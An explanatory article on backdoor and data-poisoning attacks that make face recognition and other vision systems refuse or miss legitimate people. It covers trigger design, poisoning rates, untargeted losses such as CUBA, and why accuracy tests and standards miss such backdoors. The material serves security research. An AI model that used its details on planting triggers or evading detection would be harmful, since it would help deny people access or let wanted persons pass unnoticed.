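# Backdoor attacks that cause denial of service in face recognition and other vision systems

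## How does a face recognition system decide, and what does a backdoor change?

Face recognition systems compare a face in front of a camera with faces that an operator has stored. They unlock phones, open office doors, check travellers at borders and search camera footage for wanted people. Neural networks do most of the recognition, and an attacker can plant a backdoor in a neural network. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a condition the attacker chose occurs. The condition is usually the presence of a trigger, which is a pattern, object or feature in the image, such as a particular pair of glasses.

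Most research on backdoors in face recognition deals with impersonation, where the system accepts one person as another. A backdoor can also deny service by making the system refuse or miss a legitimate person, or fail to process that person in time. Image classifiers and object detectors, which name and locate things in pictures, are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, and much of the evidence on denial comes from them.

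### From the camera to the decision

Take an employee who wants to pass an office door with a camera. She enrolled some weeks ago: the system photographed her, reduced her face to a list of numbers called an embedding, and stored that list as her template. What happens when she now looks into the camera follows a sequence that Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set out stage by stage. (The letters stand for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey paper; this one comes with extensive measurements.)

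A neural network called a detector first searches the whole picture for faces. For each face, it returns a box around it and the positions of a few landmarks, such as the eyes. The software then aligns the face without a neural network, using the landmarks to rotate and scale it until the eyes sit at fixed points. In the system that Le Roux and colleagues built, these points are at 30% and 70% of the width and about a third of the way down. A second neural network then runs the liveness check, also called antispoofing, to tell a living face from a printed photo, a screen or a mask.

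Only then does the feature extractor, a third network, turn the aligned face, by now a picture of 112 by 112 pixels, into an embedding of 512 numbers. Its training pushes two pictures of the same person towards nearby embeddings and pictures of different people towards distant ones. The last step is arithmetic. If e₁ is the stored template and e₂ the new embedding, the matcher accepts when

d(e₁, e₂) ≤ δ

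where d is a distance and δ is the threshold. Some systems use a similarity score instead, in which case a high number means a match.

The employee gets in only if every stage succeeds. If the detector finds no face, the later stages have no input, and if the landmarks are wrong, the extractor receives a misaligned face image. An attacker can corrupt a single stage, as *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) demonstrates for the liveness check.

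### One template, many templates, or a watchlist

If the employee presents a badge at the office door, the system compares her face with a single template. This is one-to-one verification, and *From Detection to Correction* (2025) gives mobile phones as its common setting. Without a badge, the system compares her face with everyone in its database, which is one-to-many identification.

A watchlist search is also one-to-many, but the person in front of the camera benefits when the system finds no match. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, call this a negative claim, meaning that the person claims, perhaps only implicitly, not to be in the database. Their example is a social service open only to people who have not yet enrolled, and the same logic applies to a watchlist. If the system fails to capture a wanted person's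 face, or captures it but finds no match, that person may get past, whereas the same failure would lock an employee out. Mansfield and Wayman warn that, for this reason, the literature uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" in conflicting ways.

Searches also differ in what they return. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) distinguishes "investigation", where the threshold is zero and the search always returns its best candidates, from "identification", where the search returns only candidates that score above a positive threshold.

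A closed-set classifier has one output for each person in its training data and can only return one of those names. *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) explains that practical face recognition rarely works with a fixed set of people, so developers usually drop the final classification layer and compare embeddings directly. The resulting open-set extractor can handle people who weren't in its training data, so adding a new employee requires a template but no retraining. Yet most of the published attacks that Unnervik reviewed used closed-set classifiers, where the attacker can tie a trigger directly to a name. An open-set extractor has no output for the employee, so an attacker has to change the embedding it produces for her face.

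### Two errors and one threshold

A matcher can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with their own template that it wrongly rejects.

An invented example shows how the threshold links the two. Ten comparisons of people with their own templates give distances of 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.34. Ten comparisons between different people give 0.21, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.41, 0.45, 0.48, 0.52, 0.57 and 0.63.

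| Threshold (accept at or below) | Same person, wrongly rejected | Different people, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.30 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The two groups overlap, so no threshold removes both errors. Real matchers separate the groups far better. In NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, the fingerprint researcher Greg Fiumara suggests that a phone might do well with one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false non-match in 100,000.

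The same setting would work poorly in a large search. With 10,000 people in the database and a false match rate of one in 10,000, a stranger would match one template per search on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be about 63%. Fiumara notes that actual search systems are more complicated than a series of one-to-one comparisons, but an operator who wants fewer false alarms still has to tighten the threshold and accept more misses.

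The false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that the whole system refuses, including those where it finds no usable face. Neither matching rate measures this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the detector misses 2% of employees, the liveness check wrongly refuses 3% of the rest, and the matcher wrongly rejects 1% of those who remain. The system then refuses 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99, or 5.9%, of genuine attempts, although its false non-match rate is only 1%.

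Mansfield and Wayman count rejections over whole transactions, which may allow several tries. If a transaction allowed three tries and each failed independently, the 5.9% would shrink to about 0.02%. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because whatever makes one try fail may still be present at the next. Fiumara's piece for NIST describes a trip home on which one airport kiosk after another rejected his face, until he found one in a corner that better blocked the light reflecting off his shaved head. A trigger that a person keeps wearing would also be present at every try, so a retry rule that copes well with ordinary errors may do little against a denial backdoor.

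### What the attacker adds

In December 2017, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, showed that a pair of ordinary reading glasses could trigger a backdoor in a face recognition system. The system identified different people wearing the glasses, at various angles to the camera, as one chosen person, while a different pair of glasses had no such effect. The systems tested were closed-set classifiers, and the aim was impersonation. Earlier work on poisoned training data had mostly tried to make a model worse overall, which its owner would soon notice, whereas Chen and colleagues wanted the model to keep performing well.

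Their formal definition sets two requirements for any backdoor. The first is that the trigger must produce the chosen effect with high probability; they suggest above 90%. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor has its intended effect. The second is that the model must perform as well as before when the trigger is absent. Clean accuracy measures this performance when the backdoor is not active.

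Attack success rates need to be read with care, because the effect they measure varies from paper to paper. Chen and colleagues count a success when a triggered picture receives the target's name. Le Roux and colleagues define success differently for each stage. In a liveness check, the attack succeeds when a triggered fake passes as live. In an extractor, it succeeds when two different people match because both carry the trigger. A rate of 100% on any of these measures does not show how often a legitimate user would be turned away.

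Unnervik gives an example that can be followed through the matcher. The trigger is a small checkerboard in the corner of the picture. If X is the original picture, T an image of the same size that holds the trigger pattern, and M a mask with ones where the pattern should appear and zeros elsewhere, the triggered picture is

X′ = (1 − M) ⊙ X + M ⊙ T

where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. In words, the pattern replaces the original inside the mask and the rest of the picture stays as it was. (With a physical trigger such as glasses, the camera does this on its own.) The system accepts two embeddings as the same person when their distance is below 0.25. Without the checkerboard, a Mrs Balk is close to her own pictures and far from those of a Mr Atkinson. With it, her embedding moves next to his, and the system accepts her as him.

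The checkerboard also moves Mrs Balk's embedding far from its usual position. A door set to open for her would therefore stay shut while the checkerboard was in view, even though the attacker built the backdoor to get somebody in. Loosening the threshold would hardly help, because a threshold loose enough to accept her at that distance would also accept most strangers.

### Two ways in

Data poisoning requires no access to the model. The attacker adds altered pictures to the training set, usually containing the trigger and carrying a false label. Because the trigger predicts that label in the training data, the network learns the association alongside its normal task. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 such pictures in a set of around 600,000 to create triggers that worked more than 90% of the time. They point out that one insider on a data collection team could add that many. In the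 "clean-label" variant, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of one person and leaves the name correct, so checking names against faces would reveal no mistake.

The other way to plant a backdoor is through the supply of the model itself. Whoever trains a network for a customer controls both the data and the training objective, and whoever hosts a finished network can replace it with a tampered copy. Unnervik describes a chain he considers common, in which one institution collects face pictures from the web and labels them automatically, a second trains a model on them and publishes it, and a third downloads and uses the model without having seen any of the earlier steps.

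No one knows how often this happens outside laboratories. In 2024, Unnervik knew of no documented real-world case of a backdoor hidden in a model's weights. By then, a security firm had found around a hundred models with dangerous code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But such code runs when someone loads the file, which is a different problem from a network that gives wrong results on faces.

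### Why an accuracy test finds nothing

A buyer will usually measure a model's error rates, but a competent backdoor does not change them, because the test pictures do not contain the trigger. This is partly because such tests are not meant to cover attacks. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), expressly excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system, and Mansfield and Wayman define a genuine attempt as one made in good faith. They also give the rule that 300 independent attempts without an error support, with 95% confidence, an error rate of 1% or less. The rule applies only to attempts like those in the test, so 300 correct results on faces without the trigger do not show how the model will treat a face with it.

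Even if the trigger appeared in the test set by chance, it would probably go unnoticed. A test with 100,000 genuine comparisons and a false non-match rate of 1% produces about 1,000 errors. If 20 of the pictures included the trigger and all 20 failed, the rate would rise to 1.02%. An analyst would have to look at the failures one by one and see what they had in common.

### Open-set systems in 2025

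Closed-set experiments like the one with the glasses didn't show whether the attack would work on the extractors in modern products. Earlier researchers had planted a backdoor in such an extractor, but they controlled the training objective as well as the data. Le Roux and colleagues found that poisoned data alone was enough. They tested five extractor architectures. When the poisoned pictures were falsely labelled, up to 100% of triggered pairs of different people matched. On clean faces, the trade-off between false rejections and false acceptances stayed close to that of untouched models. However, two of the attempted backdoors spoiled the model's normal performance, which a buyer could have noticed. The main experiments also poisoned a large share of the training pictures, 5% in the falsely labelled case, compared with less than 0.01% for Chen and colleagues.

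Extractor backdoors succeeded less often when the extractor was part of a complete system. In one configuration, only about 20% of faces with a small patch as the trigger passed the liveness check and reached the backdoored extractor, compared with 79.4% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole face. The best overall success rate for extractor backdoors in that configuration was 71.3%. Le Roux and colleagues calculate overall rates by multiplying the pass rates of the detector, the liveness check and the matcher, because an impostor has to get through all three. An attacker who wants to keep the wearer out needs only one of these stages to stop the face, so faces stopped at the liveness check would count as successes. Le Roux and colleagues exclude attacks that aim to avoid a match, so they give no success rate for that case.

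## What counts as denial of service here, and who carries the trigger?

A genuine attempt can fail in five ways. The detector may find no face, the liveness check may classify a live person as a fake, the matcher may find no match or match the person to somebody else, or the result may arrive too late to be useful. Whether a failure counts as a refusal depends on what the system is for.

| Failure | Door with a badge (one-to-one) | Door without a badge (one-to-many) | Watchlist camera |
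|---|---|---|---|
| No face found | Stays shut | Stays shut | No alarm |
| Liveness check failed | Stays shut | Stays shut | No alarm, if the system drops the face |
| No match | Stays shut | Stays shut | No alarm |
| Match to the wrong person | Stays shut | May open, under another name | Alarm for the wrong person, or none |
| No answer in time | Stays shut until staff step in | Stays shut until staff step in | Alarm after the person has gone |

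In verification, the system refuses anyone it matches to the wrong identity. In the example of Mrs Balk, the checkerboard moves her embedding next to Mr Atkinson's. If she has shown her own badge, the door stays shut. When she shows no badge, the system searches for her face and identifies her as Mr Atkinson. If he is allowed in, the door opens and the log records a visit by him instead of her, so a count of refusals would miss the attack.

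Counting late answers as denial of service requires a time limit. A four-second delay is only a nuisance if the door waits for the answer, but it amounts to a refusal at a gate that times out after three seconds.

### One missed match, two victims

The difference from impersonation fits into a short rule. Let c(q, t) be the system's decision when it compares a new picture q with a stored template t. A sound system returns "yes" when both show the same person and "no" otherwise. The backdoor in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) adds an exception: the answer is also "yes" whenever q shows the attacker's face, whatever the template, so the attacker can pass as any enrolled user. A denial backdoor adds the opposite exception:

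c(q, t) = no, whenever q meets the attacker's condition, even if q and t show the same person.

Under this rule, the same backdoor can harm either the wearer or the operator, depending on how the system is used. For example, a vendor might sell one backdoored extractor for both staff gates and watchlist cameras, with a particular cap as the trigger. An employee wearing the cap is refused entry at the gate, while a wanted man wearing it passes the camera without setting off an alarm. Both failures occur because the distance to the correct template exceeds the threshold. The second harms the operator rather than the wearer, so it is not a "denial backdoor" as the term is used here, but an experiment on either case is also evidence about the other.

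ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), a standard that covers liveness checks, names two kinds of attacker at the camera: a biometric impostor, who intends to pass as another individual, and a biometric concealer, who intends to avoid recognition as anyone the system knows. The wanted man is a concealer. The employee appears to be neither, because both definitions require intent and she only wants to get to her desk. Her attempt would count as a "bona-fide presentation", one without the goal of interfering with the system. The standard also doesn't cover whoever gave her the cap, since it deals only with attacks by the person in front of the camera. It leaves out tampering with the sensor as well. A security review built around impostors and concealers could therefore miss this kind of denial of service.

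### Who brings the trigger, and whom the system refuses

A denial backdoor can affect one chosen person, whoever carries the trigger, or everyone in view. These backdoors also differ in who puts the trigger in front of the camera. The examples in the table are invented, and the concealment case is there for comparison.

| Who brings the trigger | Whom the system refuses or misses | Example |
|---|---|---|
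| The person refused, unknowingly | Whoever carries it | A patterned lanyard handed out at a conference |
| The attacker, on the scene or the camera | Everyone in view while it is there | A lamp above the gate, or a small sticker on the lens |
| The attacker, on their own body | The attacker | A cap worn past a watchlist camera |
| Nobody, because the condition is a face | One chosen person | An employee whose own features activate the backdoor |

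An attacker can also target one person by using an object as the trigger, for instance by giving her a pair of glasses. This is less precise, because the system would also refuse entry to a colleague who borrowed the glasses.

If the trigger is in the scene, the attacker doesn't have to put anything on the victim. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) uses modified LED lamps whose modulated light leaves colour stripes in the camera's picture. The attack is meant for impersonation, and the attacker gets the striped pictures into the system during registration, but the experiment suggests that a room's lighting could carry a trigger. If such a lamp were used for denial of service, it would affect everyone under it, which is closer to an outage than to the exclusion of a particular person.

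When the victim carries the trigger, the attacker can't control how it appears on camera. Le Roux and colleagues tested a beige sticky note as a physical trigger with ten people over two days. Their backdoored extractor had a 100% success rate on digital images. In front of a real camera, the whole system wrongly matched different people holding the note about 70% of the time when both pictures came from the same day, and about 20% when they came from different days. The attack failed when a hand hid two or more sides of the note, when someone crossed it out with a pen, or when squeezing it made the lighting uneven. These rates measure false matches rather than refusals, and the test subjects were cooperating. An employee who doesn't know that her lanyard is a trigger may fold it, cover it with a coat or leave it at home, so a denial attack that depends on her is probably less reliable than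 one in which a practised concealer carries the same trigger.

### An integrity attack with an availability effect

NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, and its current edition has no obvious place for denial backdoors. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. An integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. For predictive systems, the class that includes face recognition, they list backdoor poisoning only under integrity. (According to the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues, NIST has found an error on the page of the report that contains the start of this list, but the main text also treats backdoors as integrity attacks.)

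A denial backdoor seems to belong under both headings, because it forces a wrong output and that output deprives a person of access. A reviewer using the taxonomy as a checklist would find several kinds of poisoning under availability, as well as energy-latency attacks, which require only the ability to query a model. Backdoors are not listed there, so the reviewer might conclude that they don't threaten availability.

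The availability attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list under poisoning usually damage a model for all inputs. In one early example, attackers filled "spam" messages with long runs of words from legitimate mail and added them to a spam filter's training data. The filter then blocked more legitimate mail. This is denial of service without a trigger, and the owner can usually see it in standard measures such as accuracy.

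Cole, Newman and Lin (2021), in *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services*, call poisoning of this kind "untargeted", which can cause confusion with untargeted backdoors. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, use the word for a backdoor that causes incorrect predictions in general rather than one particular wrong prediction. An untargeted backdoor can leave accuracy on clean inputs intact, since it needs to act only on triggered inputs. It is also enough for most denial of service. At the badge door, for example, the attacker only needs the employee's embedding to be far from her template.

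### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example can cause the same refusal without a backdoor. The attacker alters the picture, or the object in front of the camera, so that an unmodified model makes a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the system sees in use. That description fits triggers such as glasses or stickers, but if the trigger is the victim's own face, the attacker doesn't need to control the data in use, because the victim presents the trigger herself. A backdoor takes extra work at training time, but it lets the attacker choose any trigger, while an adversarial example has to exploit weaknesses the model already has.

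In practice, backdoors and adversarial examples are harder to separate. Karayalçin and colleagues point to earlier work in which adversarial examples made against a backdoored model tended to be classified as the backdoor's target class. A trigger could be seen as a special case of the superficial correlations that make adversarial examples work. Yet their own experiments on image classifiers suggest that the backdoor has its own direction in the network's internal space. They estimated this direction for each model by averaging the difference between its internal activations on triggered and clean images, then removed it from the weights. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The procedure requires knowledge of the trigger, so it is not a defence, and they did not test it on face recognition.

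Some work also uses "backdoor" for attacks that don't modify the network. In one method that Le Roux and colleagues include for comparison, an insider enrols while wearing an adversarial pattern, and others who wear it can later pass as the insider. The attack alters the template database, so checking the model's weights would not reveal it.

### Why not simply cover the lens?

A strip of tape over the camera denies service to everybody and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Attackers tend to choose simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls backdoors that require manipulated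 training data "far from feasible", because attackers often know little about the system they face. This objection applies strongly to outsiders but less to a supplier of data or models, who can reach the training process without breaking in and may not care which customer ends up with the backdoor.

For such an attacker, a backdoor has three advantages over tape. It is selective, so it can keep out the employee with the lanyard while letting the queue behind her through. It also lets the attacker choose the time, since it can lie dormant through acceptance tests and months of use until the lanyards are handed out. Finally, it is deniable, because a guard will see tape and remove it, but a refusal caused by a backdoor can look like one of the errors that every such system makes. ISO/IEC expect liveness checks to mistake some genuine attempts for attacks, and describe the result as a loss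 of efficiency, so an operator could attribute a few more refusals to ordinary error.

Obstruction can have some of these qualities as well. A scarf is selective, and a dirty lens is deniable. Any claim for a denial backdoor therefore needs a comparison with the trigger's effect on a clean model:

effect of the backdoor = refusal rate with the trigger on the backdoored system − refusal rate with the same trigger on a clean system

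In one configuration measured by Le Roux and colleagues, only about 20% of living people wearing a small patch reached the backdoored extractor. The patch alone stopped the other 80%, since nobody had tampered with the detector or the liveness check. (Without the patch, about 96% seem to have passed the liveness check. The published table labels that figure a false rejection rate, which hardly fits a check whose error rate was 2.8% when tested alone.) If someone built a denial backdoor into that extractor and used the same patch, the system might refuse 100% of wearers, but the backdoor could account for at most about 20 percentage points of that. With the faint wave pattern, about 75% of faces reached the extractor, so the backdoor could account for up to about 75 points of a 100% refusal rate.

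### Few direct measurements

The main system-level study doesn't include such a comparison, because Le Roux and colleagues leave out attacks that avoid a match. They excluded these attacks from the July 2025 version, titled *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*. They also exclude them from the later version, accepted for a 2026 IEEE conference, even though it covers more than 400 configurations.

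Other work on faces also concentrates on unauthorised access. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* presents it as the purpose of a backdoor attack. Cole and colleagues mention that a misclassified user may lose access to a service, but they call admitting an attacker "even worse" and devote their experiments to it. *From Detection to Correction* is a partial exception because its defence is meant to cover untargeted as well as targeted backdoors, and untargeted ones would include many that cause refusals. But one of its three conditions for a successful stealthy attack is that the system confidently misidentifies the attacker, which describes a break-in.

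Research on object detectors has gone further, because making an object disappear is a standard goal of backdoor attacks on them. Le Roux and colleagues cite attacks on pedestrian detection, but in July 2025 they knew of no earlier work that specifically targeted face detection.

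## How can a trigger make the system refuse the person who carries it?

The checkerboard trigger that let Mrs Balk pass as Mr Atkinson also moved her embedding away from her own template. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) gives the distances for a similar example, with the actor Bruce Lee in her place.

| New picture | Distance to a clean picture of Atkinson | Distance to a clean picture of Lee |
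|---|---|---|
| Atkinson | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| Lee | 1.32 | 0.09 |
| Lee with the checkerboard | 0.19 | 0.87 |

Without a backdoor, the last row would look much like the one above it. With the backdoor, Lee passes as Atkinson, but his distance from his own picture is 0.87, more than three times the threshold of 0.25. The distances are only illustrative, so they show how a refusal could happen but not how often.

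This backdoor is one-to-one, meaning it responds only to Lee with the checkerboard. An all-to-one backdoor responds to the trigger on anybody, so it could in principle shut out every user.

### One region for every wearer

An all-to-one backdoor is meant to map any face with the trigger to a reserved region of the embedding space. In the version that Le Roux and colleagues tested, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, which places a template in that region. Anyone who later wears the trigger can pass as the insider.

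Suppose an employee enrolled with a bare face and now puts on the trigger without knowing what it is. Her template hasn't changed, but her new embedding should land in the reserved region, too far from her template to match. A door that uses badges would compare her face only with her own template and refuse her. A door without badges might open under the insider's name, but if no insider has enrolled, the search will probably find no match.

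All of this is an inference, because the experiments count only false matches between wearers.

The attack with false labels, which succeeded up to 100% of the time, still worked with far fewer poisoned pictures. When Le Roux and colleagues lowered the poisoned share from 5% to 0.05% on one extractor, at least 99.5% of triggered pairs still matched on each of seven test sets. At 0.01%, the rate fell to 4.2% or less. They attribute the drop to the gaps between poisoned pictures during training. The network sees its training pictures in batches of 1,024, with about one poisoned picture for every two batches at 0.05%. At 0.01% there is only one for every ten, so the network seems to forget the trigger in between.

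The match rate also depends on whether the attacker falsifies the labels. In one complete system, with a small patch as the trigger, 97.8% of the triggered pairs that reached the extractor matched when the labels were false, but only 4.1% matched when they were correct.

### Why a false match doesn't prove a refusal

A simple model shows how all wearers could match one another without the system refusing any of them. Suppose that the matcher uses a similarity score and accepts at 0.4 or above. Treat the embedding of a person wearing the trigger as a mixture of two parts:

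e′ = a·p + b·r, with a² + b² = 1

where p is the direction of the person's own template and r is the direction that the trigger adds. Both have length one, and different people's directions are at right angles to each other and to r. The similarity between the wearer and her own template is then a, and the similarity between two different wearers is b².

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, any two wearers have a similarity of 0.64, so they all match one another and the attack success rate is 100%. Each wearer still has a similarity of 0.6 to their own template, so the system refuses nobody. With a = 0.3, the similarity between wearers rises to 0.91 and each wearer's similarity to their own template falls below the threshold. The attack success rate is still 100%, but the system now refuses everyone who wears the trigger.

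The case that applies to a real extractor probably depends on how the attacker poisoned it. If the training set contains triggered pictures of many people, all falsely labelled as one target, training moves the features of those pictures towards the target's and away from those of the people shown. That should make *a* small. If the labels are correct, the trigger appears only on the target's own pictures, so the network isn't trained to ignore the identity of anyone else who wears it. Refusal is therefore a safer prediction when the labels are false.

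Settling the question would take little extra work. Le Roux and colleagues' benchmark has 2,048 pictures of live faces from 256 people, which gives 7,168 pairs showing the same person. Someone could add the trigger to one picture in each pair and count how many pairs stop matching with the backdoored extractor and with a clean one.

### A face classifier that stops recognising people

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, measured how a trigger affects closed-set face recognition. They used a network that assigns each face to one of 2,622 people and that other researchers had already backdoored with a coloured square. On clean pictures, it gave the right name 75% of the time, 3 percentage points less than before the backdoor. With the square added, it gave the right name 10% of the time and the target's name 89% of the time.

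Most of the drop from 75% to 10% seems to come from the backdoor, even though its makers designed it for impersonation. The square covers part of the picture, and sometimes part of the face, so obstruction could explain some of the drop. But obstruction alone would be unlikely to make the system give nine out of ten people the same wrong name.

Pasquini and Böhme then rotated, resized, shifted, covered and recoloured the square to see when it would stop working. In most cases, the attack success rate fell steadily as the change grew stronger, and the share of correct names rose back towards 75%. The two shares added up to about 100% throughout, so the system gave nearly everyone either their own name or the target's. Shrinking the square weakened the attack much more than enlarging it did. Changes too small to see never brought the success rate below 50%.

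Unlike this classifier, a face matcher can return no match. A trigger that only partly works might therefore leave the wearer's face too far from both their own template and the target's to match either. The impersonation would fail, but the system would still refuse the wearer.

The square worked best when it didn't touch the face. This may be partly because the faces in those pictures were small and the network was already worse at recognising them. In a complete system, however, the software cuts out and aligns the face before passing it to the extractor, so a trigger held beside the face could be removed at that step.

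### In front of a camera

Pasquini and Böhme printed the square and asked eight volunteers to hold it next to their faces in front of a webcam. The printed square produced the target's name about as often as a digital copy in the same position, but generally with lower confidence, by an amount that varied from person to person. None of the volunteers was among the 2,622 people the network could identify, so the test couldn't show whether the square would stop it from recognising someone it otherwise would.

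The sticky-note test by Le Roux and colleagues is closer to an open-set product. They photographed the note 20 times from different angles and used the photos to poison an extractor.

The match rates, about 70% within a day and about 20% across days, are hard to convert into a refusal rate, because an impersonation needs two triggered pictures that land close together, whereas a refusal needs only one triggered picture that lands far from a clean template. If the note worked or failed at random in each picture, a 70% match rate for pairs would mean that it worked in about 84% of pictures, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7, and pairs from different days would match as often as pairs from the same day.

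Since they matched far less often, the lighting or some other condition must have made a difference. The note may have moved faces on both days but to different places. Impersonation would then fail across days, but an employee holding the note might still be shut out on either day. Alternatively, the shared conditions on a single day may have helped the pictures match, so that the note accounts for only part of the 70%. In that case, it would also be a weaker tool for denial. A comparison with clean templates of the same ten people would help distinguish these explanations.

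### Any answer except the right one

In *CUBA* (short for "controlled untargeted backdoor attack"), Wu and Zhang (2025) describe an untargeted backdoor that makes an image classifier give varying wrong answers. They overstate the gap it fills by writing that they believe all existing backdoor attacks are targeted. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) had already proposed an untargeted attack on object detectors in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*. Wu had also co-written an earlier untargeted attack on classifiers, which Wu and Zhang test and criticise in *CUBA*.

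A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In ordinary training, the label of a picture is a row of zeros with a one at the true class. For triggered pictures, Wu and Zhang flip this label, so that the true class gets a zero and all the others get a one. If y is the true class and p_t the probability of class t, the loss for a triggered picture is

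L = −Σ log p_t, summed over all classes t except y

Training lowers this loss, so it pushes the model to spread probability evenly across the wrong classes. For example, if a classifier with four classes gives 1% to the true class, 97% to one wrong class and 1% to each of the other two, the loss is about 9.2. If it keeps the true class at 1% but gives 33% to each of the three wrong classes, the loss is about 3.3.

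The method also fixes the length of the row of logits. In an ordinary targeted backdoor, training keeps raising the target's logit, and the network becomes more and more confident in it. Wu and Zhang divide the logits by their overall length before computing the loss on triggered pictures:

z̃ = z / ‖z‖

where z is the row of logits. The network can no longer lower the loss by making all its logits larger. It can only change their proportions, and the flipped labels favour equal values for the wrong classes. When several wrong classes are almost level, small differences between pictures decide which of them comes out on top, and the answers vary.

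On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in 10 classes, the backdoored classifier gave a wrong answer for 99.79% of triggered pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figure was 98.84%. On pictures without the trigger, accuracy was about 0.4 percentage points lower than for a model without the backdoor (93.49% against 93.91% on CIFAR-10, and 74.60% against 74.98% on CIFAR-100).

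Success here means any wrong answer, including those a clean model would have given anyway. The clean model was wrong on 6.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 25.0% of ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures. The attack's success rates are similar, at 99.79% on CIFAR-10 and 98.84% on CIFAR-100, but if the trigger doesn't make a clean model more accurate, the backdoor can account for at most about 94 percentage points of the first and about 74 of the second.

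### How an untargeted backdoor acquires a target

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented the earlier attack in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks With Imperceptible Trigger*. They changed the loss so that triggered pictures would receive random wrong labels, and reported a success rate of 96.48% on CIFAR-10. But Wu and Zhang found that the backdoor had in effect acquired a target, since 890 of 1,000 triggered pictures from one class were given the same wrong label.

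They attribute this to networks' tendency to take shortcuts. The earlier loss pushes a picture away from its true class, and the easiest way to reduce that loss is to move the picture into the nearest other class. In the four-class example, both results gave the true class a probability of 1%. A loss that depended only on that probability would be the same for both, so training would not favor the even spread.

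If the trigger makes the system identify every wearer as the same colleague, this makes no difference at a door with badges. Without badges, all wearers might get in under that colleague's name, and somebody might notice his repeated arrivals in the log. Spreading the identifications across different people makes this pattern less visible. It also helped the CUBA attack get past several detection methods that look for a fixed link between a trigger and a class.

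Wu and Zhang measure the spread with what they call a dispersibility score. If H is the number of possible target classes and p_j the share of successful attacks that end in class j, the score is

DS = 1 − √[ (1/H) · Σ (p_j − 1/H)² ]

A perfectly even spread gives a score of 1. The lowest possible score isn't 0, however, because it depends on the number of classes. Suppose that there are 10 classes and every attack ends in the same one. That class has a share of 1, which is 0.9 above the even share of 0.1, and each of the other nine is 0.1 below it. The squares add up to 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Dividing by 10 gives 0.09, the square root is 0.3, and the score is 0.70. In general, the floor is

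1 − √(H − 1) / H

which comes to about 0.90 for 100 classes. A score of 0.90 would thus show a fairly good spread on CIFAR-10 and a complete collapse on CIFAR-100. To compare the results, one can ask how far each score lies along the way from its floor to 1.

| Attack | Classes | Score | Floor | Distance covered from floor to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack, as tested by Wu and Zhang | 10 | 0.733 | 0.700 | 11% |
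| CUBA on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.927 | 0.700 | 76% |
| CUBA on CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.971 | 0.900 | 70% |

CUBA's raw score was higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but with the floors removed, its answers were spread slightly less evenly on CIFAR-100.

The score can also mislead when it pools all the classes. If a backdoor made the model label every cat a dog, every dog a truck, and so on, with a different fixed target for each class, the wrong answers over the whole test set would be perfectly even and the score would be 1, although each class had a single target. The 0.733 for the earlier attack seems to describe pictures from one class only, so if the scores for CUBA pool all the classes, the comparison between the two methods is biased in CUBA's favor. The 890 pictures are still good evidence that the earlier attack collapsed, but a count for each true class would be better evidence that CUBA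 doesn't.

### What low confidence does at a door

Some classifiers have a reject option and return a name only if its probability is high enough, say above 50%. If the probability were spread evenly over the wrong classes, the highest would be about 11% with 10 classes and about 1% with 100. Small differences between the wrong classes can make the real figures higher. A classifier with a reject option would answer "unknown".

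Wu and Zhang count an attack as successful when the classifier returns a wrong class, and their tests include no reject option. For an attacker who wants to deny someone access, "unknown" works as well as a wrong name and may be better, because it doesn't open the door for the wrong person or put an innocent colleague in the log. An operator who adds a reject option to avoid misidentifying people would turn this backdoor's wrong names into refusals. Staff can resolve an "unknown" by checking a badge, which is an improvement, but the employee still has to wait for them.

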